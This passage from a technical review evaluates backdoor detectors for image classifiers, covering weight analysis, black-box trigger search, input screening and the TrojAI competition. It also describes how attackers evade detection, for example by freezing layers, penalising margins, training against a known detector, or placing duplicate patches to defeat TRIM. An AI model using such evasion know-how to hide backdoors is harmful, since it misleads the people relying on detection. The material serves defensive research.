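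DFBScanner therefore starts with 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias, and selects the most useful ones for each network design and dataset. It combines them into one score per class. If $s$ is the list of scores for the suspect network and $\bar s$ is the average list for clean networks, the defender computes their cosine similarity,

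$$\frac{s\cdot\bar s}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert\bar s\rVert}$$

and rejects the network if the similarity is too low. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

The abstract reports a detection rate of 97.17% and a false-positive rate of 0.95%. These come from a subset with only 210 clean networks, of which DFBScanner flagged two. In the full test, it detected 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored networks and flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones. Detection also varied by architecture. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 100% for ResNet18 but 80% for VGG16 and 66% for a small convolutional network.

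### How unfamiliar were the attacks?

The table compares each detector's date with the date of the newest attack its designers tested it on. The last three columns describe each paper's main test, using the CIFAR-10 results for the two detectors from 2022.

| Detector | Date | Newest attack tested | Networks in main test | Detected | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | May 2022 | February 2022 | 300 backdoored, 30 clean | 91.3% | 13.3% |
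| Adaptive Adversarial Probe | 2022 | 2021 | 360 backdoored | 85.6% | Not reported |
| HTell | May 2026 | 2024 | 4,850 backdoored, 426 clean | 99.0% | 2.1% |
| DFBScanner | May 2026 | 2024 | 4,320 backdoored, 382 clean | 97.2% | 4.2% |

The designers already knew every attack in the table, but an attack may still be new to the detector if they left it out when they set the thresholds.

MM-BD passes this test easily because its original form uses a fixed significance level and learns nothing from backdoored networks. The two detectors from 2026 do learn from them. DFBScanner's statistics and thresholds were chosen using 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks, which covered all ten attacks in the main test. HTell needed 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks. The high detection rates of these two detectors in the main tests therefore mostly show that they recognise further examples of attacks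 they were tuned on.

Yu and colleagues checked how much this matters by tuning DFBScanner on a random half of the attacks and testing it on all of them. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 91.2% to 88.2%. They don't report the unfamiliar half separately, but if the rate for the familiar half stayed at 91.2%, the rate for the unfamiliar half would be about 85%, a modest loss. However, the ten attacks all date from 2017 to 2022 and several resemble each other, so leaving out five at random is a fairly mild test.

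HTell's results on LOTUS, Adap-Patch and DFBA are more informative, because its designers kept the settings from the main test and apparently had not tuned it on these attacks. It detected 87 of 88 LOTUS and Adap-Patch backdoors and flagged 3 of 88 clean networks. It detected all 64 DFBA backdoors and flagged none of 64 clean networks. This is the best evidence here that a detector can find a kind of backdoor it was not tuned for, although it comes from HTell's own designers.

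Clean-label attacks may not produce one class with an unusually high response, so for these attacks the designers replaced HTell's rule with a comparison to clean networks, tuned partly on 24 further backdoored networks. The new version detected 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors, including Narcissus, but wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean networks. These results are little evidence of how the original rule would handle a new clean-label attack.

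A defender may also have no trustworthy networks for tuning. Yu and colleagues simulated a public collection in which a few networks have backdoors and the defender doesn't know which. They had DFBScanner flag the networks that least resembled the rest. With three backdoored networks for each combination of dataset and design, it flagged 51 of the 54 backdoored networks and none of the 382 clean ones. This works well when the defender has many networks for the same task and most of them are clean, but a buyer with a single network has nothing to compare it with.

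### An assumption about the model

These detectors rely on assumptions about the network instead of the trigger. MM-BD assumes that the target class stands out from the other classes. BARBIE and DFBScanner assume that clean networks resemble one another and that a backdoored network looks different. HTell's original rule relies on both assumptions, since it looks for one dominant class but takes its threshold from other networks. These detectors cover more triggers than a search for a patch does, but an attack can violate their assumptions too.

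In an all-to-all attack, every class is the target for pictures from a different source class, so MM-BD has no clean classes from which to estimate a normal margin. The margins are still unusually large, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues could use them to separate the target classes from the classes of clean networks almost perfectly. But this required ten clean networks for the same task, and MM-BD's threat model assumes the defender has none, because a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect network.

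The other detectors also rely on reference networks here. The version of HTell that compares networks found 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and flagged 8 of 210 clean networks. BARBIE found 592 of the backdoors and flagged 120 of the clean networks. DFBScanner detected all 120 backdoors it was tested on.

The attacker can also keep the backdoor out of the part of the network that the detector examines. HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on German traffic signs when its designers trained a clean network, froze its head, and then trained a backdoor into the earlier layers. Clean accuracy dropped by less than one point, and the attack success rate rose slightly. Freezing the final layer also defeated DFBScanner, which detected 11.7% and 2.5% of these backdoors.

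Feeding the random features into an earlier block instead brought HTell's detection rate back up to 92.1% and 89.3%. The paper doesn't report how many clean networks this version flagged. An attacker who expected it could presumably freeze that block too, as long as enough layers were left to learn the backdoor, but how many layers that takes is unknown.

Grond might also violate the new assumption, since it spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Neither 2026 paper includes Grond among its attacks, although it was public by then.

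The MM-BD paper also describes how to evade the method. An attacker can continue training a backdoored network with an extra penalty on the target class's maximum margin. A strong enough penalty hid the backdoor but lowered the ASR and clean accuracy. A better version also increases the margins of the other classes, so that the target no longer stands out. The resulting network had an ASR of 96.0% and a clean accuracy of 88.8%, a couple of points below an ordinary backdoored network, and MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34.

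Wang, Xiang and colleagues stress that this attack is slow. One pass through the data took 642 minutes, while all of normal training took 35. But the attack needed only one pass, and 11 hours on a graphics card is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who plans to distribute the network widely.

All of these evasions require control of the training. Someone who can only poison data can't freeze a layer or penalise a margin, and would have to find poisoned pictures that have the same effect. Post-training detectors may therefore be more dependable when an honest trainer has used poisoned data than when the trainer is the attacker. A buyer who downloads a finished network from a stranger usually can't rule out that the trainer was the attacker.

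## Can a defender who sees only outputs keep up?

A customer of an online service can only send in pictures and read the answers. Unlike a buyer who downloads the network, they don't have its weights, so they cannot use detectors that need access to the network itself, such as HTell and DFBScanner. Some services return a probability for every class, while others return only the top label.

A customer searching for triggers learns much more from full confidence scores than from the top label alone. Suppose a small patch lowers a network's confidence in "frog" from 93% to 91%. With full scores, the customer can see that the patch is a step towards a working trigger and build on it. With only the top label, they get "frog" both times and learn almost nothing.

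Customers can use the outputs to judge the model before they rely on it, to flag suspicious pictures while it is in use, or to clean each picture before the model classifies it. To judge the model, they have to find evidence of a trigger they have never seen. If they flag or clean pictures, the attacker eventually supplies the trigger in one of them.

### Searching for a trigger with full scores

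Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, adapted Neural Cleanse for a customer who sees the model's full scores but not its weights. Their method, B3D, also searches for an unusually small patch. Neural Cleanse improves its patch using gradients, which describe how the loss changes as each pixel changes, but computing them requires the weights. B3D instead estimates the gradients by trying random variations of the patch.

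For the mask, B3D gives each pixel a probability $q$ of belonging to the patch, controlled by an adjustable number $\theta$. It draws $k$ random masks $m_1,\dots,m_k$ from these probabilities, measures the loss $F(m_j)$ of each one, and estimates the gradient for $\theta$ as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}F(m_j)\cdot 2\,(m_j-q)$$

If masks that include a certain pixel tend to have a lower loss, B3D raises that pixel's probability in the next step. It finds the patch's colours in a similar way, by adding random noise to them.

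Dong and colleagues used 50 samples for the mask and 50 for the colours, so each step takes 100 queries for each picture in the batch. With an assumed batch of 32 pictures and 1,000 steps for each of ten classes, the search would take 32 million queries. Neural Cleanse would process 320,000 pictures in the same number of steps.

In tests on hundreds of networks, B3D correctly identified 97.5% of CIFAR-10 networks as backdoored or clean, compared with 95.0% for Neural Cleanse. Both scored 100% on German traffic signs and 96.0% on ImageNet. A version of B3D that needs no clean pictures did almost as well. It adjusts random pictures until the network's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Without this step, if the network classified most of the pictures as "airplane", a tiny patch would seem enough to make it predict that class, and B3D would raise a false alarm.

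B3D therefore lost no accuracy by working without the model's weights, but like Neural Cleanse, it assumes that the trigger is small and fixed. Input-aware triggers and warps violate that assumption.

*DeBackdoor* (2025) replaces the estimated gradients with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. It reports the trigger, the target class and the success rate, which a customer could check directly. The paper claims better results than earlier detectors in tests with eight attacks, five network designs and five datasets. Like any search for triggers, it can find only triggers that its candidates can imitate.

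### Judging a model by its labels

Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, took on the harder case, in which the customer sees only the top label. To test whether "airplane" is a target class, AEVA mixes a clean frog with a real airplane until the network is on the verge of changing its answer. Near this boundary a slight change can flip the label, so the label becomes informative. AEVA then makes $N$ slight random changes $u_i$ to the mixed picture $x$ and computes

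$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(x+\delta u_i)\,u_i$$

where $S$ is 1 if the network answers "airplane" and −1 if it doesn't, and $\delta$ is 0.01. The result points roughly in the direction that makes "airplane" more likely.

AEVA uses these estimates to find a small change that turns the frog into an "airplane". In a backdoored network, this change tends to concentrate on the pixels where the trigger goes, so its largest value is unusually high. Guo and colleagues proved this for a linear model when the number of poisoned pictures grows without limit. In a real CIFAR-10 network the difference was less clear, and 47% of the largest values for the target class were within the range for clean classes. AEVA therefore takes the maximum over several pictures. If the pictures are independent, the chance that six of them all fall within the clean range is

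$$0.47^6\approx 0.011$$

The customer then compares the classes using the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse, but with a threshold of 4 instead of 2. Guo and colleagues chose 4 using clean and backdoored networks.

AEVA correctly identified 91.7% of backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. A detection counted as correct only if AEVA flagged the target class and no other. It also correctly classified 95.4% of clean networks on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. The four attacks tested included BadNets and a translucent patch, both with 4×4 triggers.

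Each gradient estimate took 200 queries, and the customer needed up to 40 clean pictures per class. A single estimate for every picture and every possible target in a ten-class network therefore takes

$$10\times 9\times 40\times 200=720{,}000\text{ queries}$$

and the search takes several steps. With 200 classes the figure rises to 318 million. Guo and colleagues found that AEVA could still detect most backdoors on Tiny-ImageNet with clean pictures from only eight classes, which would reduce it to about 13 million.

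AEVA works only when the trigger is concentrated in a few pixels. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64×64 pixels, it stopped working once the trigger reached about 14×14. When the attacker planted three different patches for one target class, the detection rate fell to 48.3%, but summing the five largest values instead of using one restored it to 88.3%.

A faint trigger spread over the whole picture also lacks this property. Guo and colleagues consider such triggers impractical because they make the network too sensitive. When they added slight random noise to clean pictures, networks with a full-picture trigger at 10% opacity misclassified 67.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for a clean network. A customer could run this check with very few queries. But an attacker could probably get past it by training the network on noisy pictures with correct labels, much as Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet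 to ignore random warps.

### Learning what backdoored networks look like

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD, a method that trains a second classifier to predict whether a network has a backdoor from the network's outputs on a few fixed inputs. This avoids having to search for a trigger in each suspect network.

To get examples for this classifier, the defender trains 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 backdoored ones, called shadow models. Each backdoored network gets a random trigger from the family

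$$T(x)=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,\delta+\alpha x\big)$$

which adds a transparency $\alpha$ to the earlier patch formula. With a small mask and $\alpha=0$, this is an opaque patch. With a mask over the whole picture and a high $\alpha$, it is a faint blended trigger. The defender also picks a random target class and a random poisoning rate between 5% and 50%.

MNTD uses only ten queries. It starts with ten pictures of random noise and adjusts them while it trains the classifier, so that the outputs of clean and backdoored shadow models differ as much as possible. For a ten-class network, the ten queries return 100 probabilities, which are the classifier's only input. Training the 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours for MNIST, but judging a network then took under 3 milliseconds.

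On CIFAR-10, MNTD had an AUC of 92.0% for patches and 95.5% for blended triggers. Xu and colleagues then tested it on backdoors that the shadow models did not include. The AUC was between 89.4% and 97.6% for five trigger shapes that changed far more pixels than the patches in training, 98.6% for all-to-all attacks, and 98.9% for an attack that edits a trained network. When the suspect network had a different design from all the shadow models, the AUC was between 81% and 90% on a cat and dog image task.

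All five new shapes still fit the formula above, although Xu and colleagues claim that MNTD makes no assumptions about the attack. The other attacks change what the backdoor does or how the attacker plants it, but still use a fixed pattern. The tests did not include warped or input-aware triggers, which don't fit the formula. Xu and colleagues suggest adding new kinds of trigger to the family as they appear. This would keep MNTD up to date with published attacks, but the family would still lack any new kind of trigger that an attacker invents and doesn't publish.

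Qiu and colleagues' re-test suggested that the classifier may also learn something other than backdoors, such as how long a network was trained. The shadow models are trained on only 2% of the training data, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy was just 39%, compared with 61% for the networks under test.

An attacker who knows the classifier and its ten queries can add the classifier's output to the training loss as a penalty. Xu and colleagues tried this, and the backdoored networks always evaded MNTD with almost no loss of accuracy or ASR. They then gave the classifier random weights that the attacker could not know, and adjusted only the queries. Against attackers who had trained their networks to fool a different random classifier, this version had an AUC of 94.8% for patch triggers and 75.6% for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

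### Flagging a picture by changing it

STRIP needs full scores, but two methods from 2023 need only the top label.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all the pixel values in a picture by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cap the results at full brightness. A photograph of a frog soon turns mostly white, and the network's answer usually changes. But a black-and-white patch stays exactly the same, because black multiplied by anything is black and white is already at the maximum. If the patch triggers a backdoor, the network should keep answering "airplane". The score is the share of the brightened copies that receive the original label:

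$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[f(n\cdot x)=f(x)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of multipliers, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the labels match. With five multipliers, the customer makes six queries per picture. At a threshold of 0.5, the customer rejects a picture if at least three of the five copies keep its label.

The effect also occurred with ISSBA, an attack with faint triggers that differ from picture to picture, so SCALE-UP doesn't require the trigger to be a patch. Guo and colleagues report that STRIP's AUC was 49.8% against ISSBA and 47.5% against WaNet, no better than guessing. They support SCALE-UP with a theorem about a simplified model, but it applies as the number of poisoned pictures approaches the number of clean ones, which is far from the case when an attacker poisons 0.3% of the data.

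SCALE-UP relies on the trigger surviving brightening better than the rest of the picture does, so it should miss a trigger that disappears when the picture gets brighter. Clean pictures from some classes also keep their label when brightened, which causes false alarms. A customer with a few clean pictures from each class can correct for this by measuring how consistently each class normally keeps its label. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes an attack for which SCALE-UP gave similar scores to pictures with and without the trigger, though the comparison used only 20 pictures from one class. In the broader re-test by Abad and colleagues, SCALE-UP left most backdoors working on ImageNet-1K.

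TeCo, the method that Liu, Li and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on corruption robustness, uses many kinds of damage instead of one. The customer blurs the picture, adds noise, changes the contrast and so on, each at increasing levels of severity. For each kind of corruption $k$, they record the lowest level $s_k$ at which the label changes. With $K$ kinds of corruption, the score is the standard deviation of these levels:

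$$\text{TeCo}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-\bar s)^2}$$

where $\bar s$ is their average. A clean picture tends to withstand different corruptions about equally well. A trigger may disappear under a slight blur, which restores the correct label, but survive any change in brightness. Suppose there are five levels and a label that never changes counts as level 6. A clean frog whose label changes at levels 3, 4, 3 and 4 scores 0.5, while a triggered one with levels 1, 6, 2 and 6 scores 2.3.

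TeCo needs more queries than SCALE-UP. A common research set has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels each, which would take up to 75 extra queries per picture. TeCo also relies on the trigger withstanding some kinds of corruption better than others. An attacker could try to corrupt the poisoned pictures during training so that the trigger withstands all kinds about equally well.

### Cleaning the picture

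A customer can clean every picture without first deciding whether it contains a trigger. ZIP degrades the whole picture, for example by blurring it, to destroy any trigger. It then uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, to restore the lost detail. This assumes that the blur destroys the trigger but leaves enough of the picture to reconstruct. A large patch or a trigger made of broad shapes may survive.

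SampDetox adds weak noise to the whole picture and removes it with a diffusion model, which erases faint triggers. It then applies stronger noise where the first step changed the picture most, to erase visible patches. The defence therefore works only if the trigger is fragile or stands out from its surroundings. A robust trigger that looks like an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face, may survive both steps.

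Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, try to remove only the trigger. Their method, TRIM, needs no clean pictures and sees only the network's predictions. It uses a public model to divide the picture into regions, such as an object, part of an object or a patch. It ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because this is probably the main subject or the background. It then erases each remaining region in turn, fills the gap to match its surroundings, and asks the network for a label:

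$$d_i=\mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde x_i)\neq f(x)\big]$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the picture $x$ without region $i$. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. At the end, it fills in all the suspicious regions of the original picture at once and uses the network's label for the result. It also stores a description of every region it has tested, so it can skip the test when a similar region appears.

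The main tests used a ResNet-50 and a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The "physical" trigger imitates a patch in a photographed scene, the "dynamic" trigger varies between pictures, and the "distributed" trigger is split into separate parts.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, ZIP | ASR, TRIM | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
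| BadNets | 97.2 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 91.3 | 87.2 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 91.0 | 87.9 |
| Physical | 100.0 | 23.7 | 4.7 | 93.7 | 84.5 |
| Label-consistent | 99.0 | 88.2 | 1.2 | 92.0 | 82.5 |
| Dynamic | 93.5 | 55.1 | 3.6 | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| Two triggers | 91.6 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 89.7 | 84.1 |
| Distributed | 88.2 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
| Input-aware | 98.1 | 31.4 | 16.3 | 90.6 | 86.0 |

TRIM also worked on ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs. There it cut the ASR of VSSC, an attack that edits a fitting object into each picture, from 91.6% to 5.1%. The main result for ImageNet-10 is that TRIM cut the average ASR of five other attacks from 78.5% to 5.1%. However, one of the five barely worked even without a defence, with an ASR of only 10.5%. Over the other four, the average fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

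The main comparison used 3×3 triggers, apparently even for the blended attack, although the paper's title implies that TRIM handles more than small patches. A second test used 7×7 triggers. TRIM ignores regions larger than a quarter of the picture, so it would probably miss a faint image blended over the whole frame. The main experiments include no warping or frequency trigger. TRIM did worst against the input-aware attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that this attack's triggers are hard to isolate and rarely match the stored descriptions. The first reason probably matters more, because TRIM tests any region it does not recognise.

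Some of the figures are hard to explain. In one test the attacker had no target class, so any wrong label counted as a success. With TRIM, clean accuracy averaged 80.0%, so about 20% of clean pictures were mislabelled, yet the ASR was 4.0%. Triggered pictures should not be classified more accurately than clean ones after TRIM is applied, so the ASR must leave out ordinary mistakes. With the 7×7 triggers, average clean accuracy was two points higher with TRIM than without it, even though TRIM can only erase parts of clean pictures.

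TRIM needs more queries and time for larger pictures. It tests about four regions in a CIFAR-10 picture and 52 in an ImageNet-10 picture, using one query per region. On the larger pictures it fills the gaps with a diffusion model, which takes 5.9 seconds per reconstruction according to the text. At that rate, 52 regions would take about five minutes, but elsewhere the paper reports about 7 seconds for all the regions in a picture. A simpler filling method takes 0.02 seconds. With its stored descriptions, TRIM had to fill only 10% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10 after 1,000 pictures.

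The main experiments include no attack designed to evade TRIM, although the way TRIM works suggests one. TRIM relies on the answer changing when it removes a single region. If the attacker puts the same patch in two corners and either one is enough to activate the backdoor, removing them one at a time doesn't change the answer. TRIM would then store both patches as harmless and might skip testing them in later pictures. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a weak trigger can go undetected while a stronger one controls the answer. TRIM did well against two triggers, which suggests that one of them usually controlled the answer or that the network needed both.

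### What weights and live pictures add

A customer without the weights loses little accuracy in detecting backdoors with small, fixed triggers. In twelve comparisons covering four attacks and three datasets, AEVA was more accurate than Neural Cleanse in six, less accurate in five and equal in one. DL-TND, a later detector that uses the weights, was more accurate than AEVA in all twelve, usually by between one and five points. The customer's larger disadvantage is needing hundreds of queries to estimate what someone with the weights can calculate in one pass.

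For other triggers the customer loses more, because the detectors that look for effects on the network instead of a pattern mostly need access to its internals. MM-BD is a partial exception. Wang, Xiang and colleagues compute a class's lead from the raw scores $g$, but the probabilities $p$ contain the same information:

$$g_c(x)-g_k(x)=\ln\frac{p_c(x)}{p_k(x)}$$

A customer who sees full scores could in principle estimate the gradients and run MM-BD. But with a lead of 50, the runner-up's probability is about $2\times10^{-22}$. A service that rounds its scores would report this as zero, so the customer could not distinguish a lead of 50 from a lead of 75.

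The customer also cannot prune or fine-tune a network that belongs to someone else. Dong and colleagues suggest rejecting any picture that contains the trigger B3D has recovered. This helps only if the recovered trigger resembles the real one.

A defender who screens live pictures receives the real trigger when an attacker uses the backdoor, so they don't have to guess its form. Access to the weights does not give this advantage. An attacker can freeze the head to hide a backdoor from HTell, but to use the backdoor they must submit a picture that contains the trigger, and the trigger must change the network's answer. Screening also continues to work if the vendor replaces the network after the customer has tested it.

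Triggered pictures may be very rare, so even a low error rate on clean pictures can mean many more mistakes than attacks stopped. Suppose that 100 in a million pictures carry a trigger, and that a screen catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of clean pictures. It would stop 95 attacks and reject about 50,000 clean pictures. Cleaning gives every picture an answer, but some of the answers are wrong. In the five main CIFAR-10 tests, TRIM lowered clean accuracy by six points on average, which would mean about 60,000 extra mistakes in a million pictures. A bank that checks faces might accept that many mistakes to stop 100 intruders, but a service that sorts holiday photographs probably would not.

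## How did detectors do on hidden test models?

The designers of HTell, AEVA and most other detectors built or chose the networks for their own tests. In the TrojAI programme, different teams built the detectors and the test models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the programme in February 2019 and contracted research teams to build detectors from 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several research laboratories built the models and ran the tests.

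IARPA's TrojAI programme concentrated on detecting backdoors in models after training. Its web page gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train the system to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian, and could then trigger the backdoor with the patch, without altering a picture.

### Hidden models, known kinds of trigger

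For each round, NIST trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided it into three sets. It published the training set for the teams and kept the test set on its own machines. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran these without a network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it could tune its detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST therefore kept a third set, the holdout set, to check whether good test scores carried over to other models.

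According to Reese and colleagues, NIST withheld the test models, not just their labels, so that people could not examine them by hand. The programme's goal was to develop detectors that work automatically.

This design prevented teams from leaving out models that their detectors handled badly, as they could when running their own tests. Every test also included clean models, so false alarms counted against a detector, unlike in the ten-model test by Abad and colleagues.

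NIST hid the individual test models, but all three sets came from the same collection, so teams could learn from the training models which kinds of trigger to expect. A good score therefore means that a detector recognised new examples of a familiar kind of backdoor.

### Polygons and colour filters

In the early image rounds, NIST made artificial pictures by placing an object such as a traffic sign over a photograph of a street. It then added a coloured polygon to the object or the background as the trigger. It also changed the labels of the triggered pictures, so these were dirty-label attacks. Some triggers worked on every class and others on only one. A model could have up to four triggers.

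Some polygons triggered the backdoor only in one part of the picture, or only in a certain colour. To make a trigger work on only one class, NIST also trained the model on correctly labelled pictures of other classes with the same polygon. Qi and colleagues used a similar technique to make poisoned pictures harder to find.

Other triggers were colour filters like those on Instagram, such as a sepia tone over the whole picture. These should be hard to find by searching for a small patch. The rounds still covered only some of the published attacks. Reese and colleagues describe no clean-label attacks, warps or input-aware triggers in them, although WaNet and the input-aware attack were public before the last image-classification round for detectors, in September 2022.

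### Scores in the image rounds

NIST first ranked detectors by their cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if model $i$ has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the detector's reported probability that it does. Lower scores are better. A detector that always reports 50% scores 0.69, and NIST set the target at half of that, about 0.35.

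This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, that model's term in the sum is 2.3, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding backdoors. NIST later switched to the AUC, which depends only on whether a detector scores backdoored models higher than clean ones.

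The table gives the trigger inversion results of groups from Purdue University, the research institute SRI, and Indiana University Bloomington. Each entry is the AUC, with the cross-entropy in brackets.

| Round | Training / test / holdout models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| August 2020 | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
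| December 2020 | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| February 2021 | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| September 2022 | 288 / 216 / 216 | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |

Reese and colleagues describe the AUCs as generally high and consistent, but Indiana's are not. All three of Indiana's cross-entropies are also worse than a detector would get by answering 50% every time.

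Purdue reached an AUC of 0.91 in June 2020, and SRI reached 0.86 in September 2022. The lower score doesn't show that detection got worse, because the scores come from different teams and SRI had far fewer training models to learn from than Purdue did. The difference could also be due to chance, since the test sets were small. If half of the models in each set had backdoors, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.85 to 0.97 for Purdue's score and 0.81 to 0.91 for SRI's. A method that examines weights reached an AUC of 0.99 in the 2022 round, so that round wasn't harder for every kind of detector.

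### How the teams searched for triggers

Neural Cleanse's class-by-class search takes too long when a detector must check hundreds of models. Purdue's K-Arm also works on one class at a time but keeps switching between them. It mostly picks classes where the candidate trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly, and picks some at random so that it doesn't drop the right class too early. In one TrojAI model, the trigger for the true target class was larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round of the search. K-Arm found the target class because it also uses how fast the trigger is shrinking. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

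A search over pixels often returns scattered specks that fool the network but look nothing like a polygon. To counter this, SRI's TopoTrigger penalises candidate triggers that have many disconnected pieces. It also looks for several different candidates, in case the first is wrong. A second classifier then uses the candidates' shape, colour and how well they change the network's answer to decide whether the model has a backdoor. This classifier learns from the published training models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number.

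The preference for compact shapes suits polygon triggers but could be a disadvantage with others. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that trigger inversion can also work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class. The teams also studied how to defeat the technique, using a method called GRASP. They trained backdoored models to respond less smoothly around triggered pictures, so that gradients no longer led the search to the trigger.

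### Why weight analysis weakened on large models

Other detectors analyse the weights without running the model. One group computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the average, the extremes and the singular values (which summarise the structure of a weight matrix), and trained a classifier on these statistics from clean and backdoored models.

The method that reached 0.99 uses the weights themselves. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, selects the 25 most informative groups of weights, and picks 1,000 individual weights from them. If $\theta$ is the list of selected weights, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

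$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\theta+b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the training models.

Looking for backdoors in a model's weights works well when all the models started from the same public network. NIST trained its early image models from scratch, but made later ones by fine-tuning networks that others had already trained. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the effects of a backdoor are easier to see.

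Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare because they can learn the same neurons in a different order, so the weight in a given position can do a different job in each network. The designers tested this on models from a 2022 competition, repeatedly setting aside 10% of the labelled models for testing. Their method had an AUC of only 0.54 for networks that read handwritten digits and 0.44 for transformers trained on German traffic signs, about the same as guessing. Sorting the weights in each group by size removes the effect of their order, and it raised the AUC to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting also discards information, and on the September 2022 models it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for transformers.

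Sorting even helped with an unfamiliar trigger. In an experiment with small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the designers trained the detector on one of two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark, and tested it on the other. The AUC was as high as 0.99. However, both triggers are fixed patterns, and the designers built these models themselves.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis generally worked less well on larger models. They argue that a small network needs most of its weights for its ordinary task, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably. A large network has spare capacity, and many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor. A detector also has more weights to examine in a large model, so it needs more example models to learn which weights matter.

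They tested this by varying the model size while keeping the dataset and trigger type the same, and detection became less accurate as size increased. They warn that other differences between network designs may have contributed. In the September 2022 round, the method scored slightly higher on transformers (0.98) than on MobileNet (0.96), a small design meant for phones. How a model was trained may therefore matter as much as its size.

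### Did the detectors overfit?

A detector can do well on a hidden test and still depend on features of that round. Reese and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. An overfitted detector has memorised the models its designers used instead of learning what backdoors have in common. An over-specialised one works on its own round but fails on others.

To look for overfitting, NIST ran detectors from the February 2021 round on the training set and the two hidden sets (test and holdout), and measured how their cross-entropy changed from one submission to the next. The first submission from the group that included Purdue did poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, so they had probably memorised the training data. The fifth did worse than those three on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. SRI's last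 submission showed a similar improvement. A third group, which combined SRI with Stony Brook University, made many submissions but never came close to the target.

Several detectors therefore overfitted the training models to some degree. But they did not do markedly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not exploited their repeated submissions. A separate analysis of 14 detectors from the same round supports this, since the set a model came from changed the detectors' estimated accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

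The first round provided similar evidence. In *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a notice to participants, NIST reported that several teams had also met the target on the holdout set, and concluded that they had not overfitted the test set. The holdout set had only 100 models, so individual scores were imprecise. One entry had a cross-entropy of 0.40 with a margin of error of about 0.12, which is too wide to tell whether it had missed the target of 0.35.

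NIST checked for over-specialisation by running detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from all three rounds. In the results below, "Purdue" means the group that included Purdue, and "ARM-UCSD" means a group from the chip designer ARM and the University of California San Diego.

| Detectors submitted in | Team | Same round | Earlier rounds | Later rounds |
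|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue | Good | – | Slight success in December, poor in February |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | – | Slight success in both |
| December 2020 | ARM-UCSD | Good | Poor | Poor |
| December 2020 | SRI | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
| December 2020 | Purdue | Good | Several good in August | Poor |
| February 2021 | SRI | Good | Poor | – |
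| February 2021 | Purdue | Good | Some good in August, fair in December | – |

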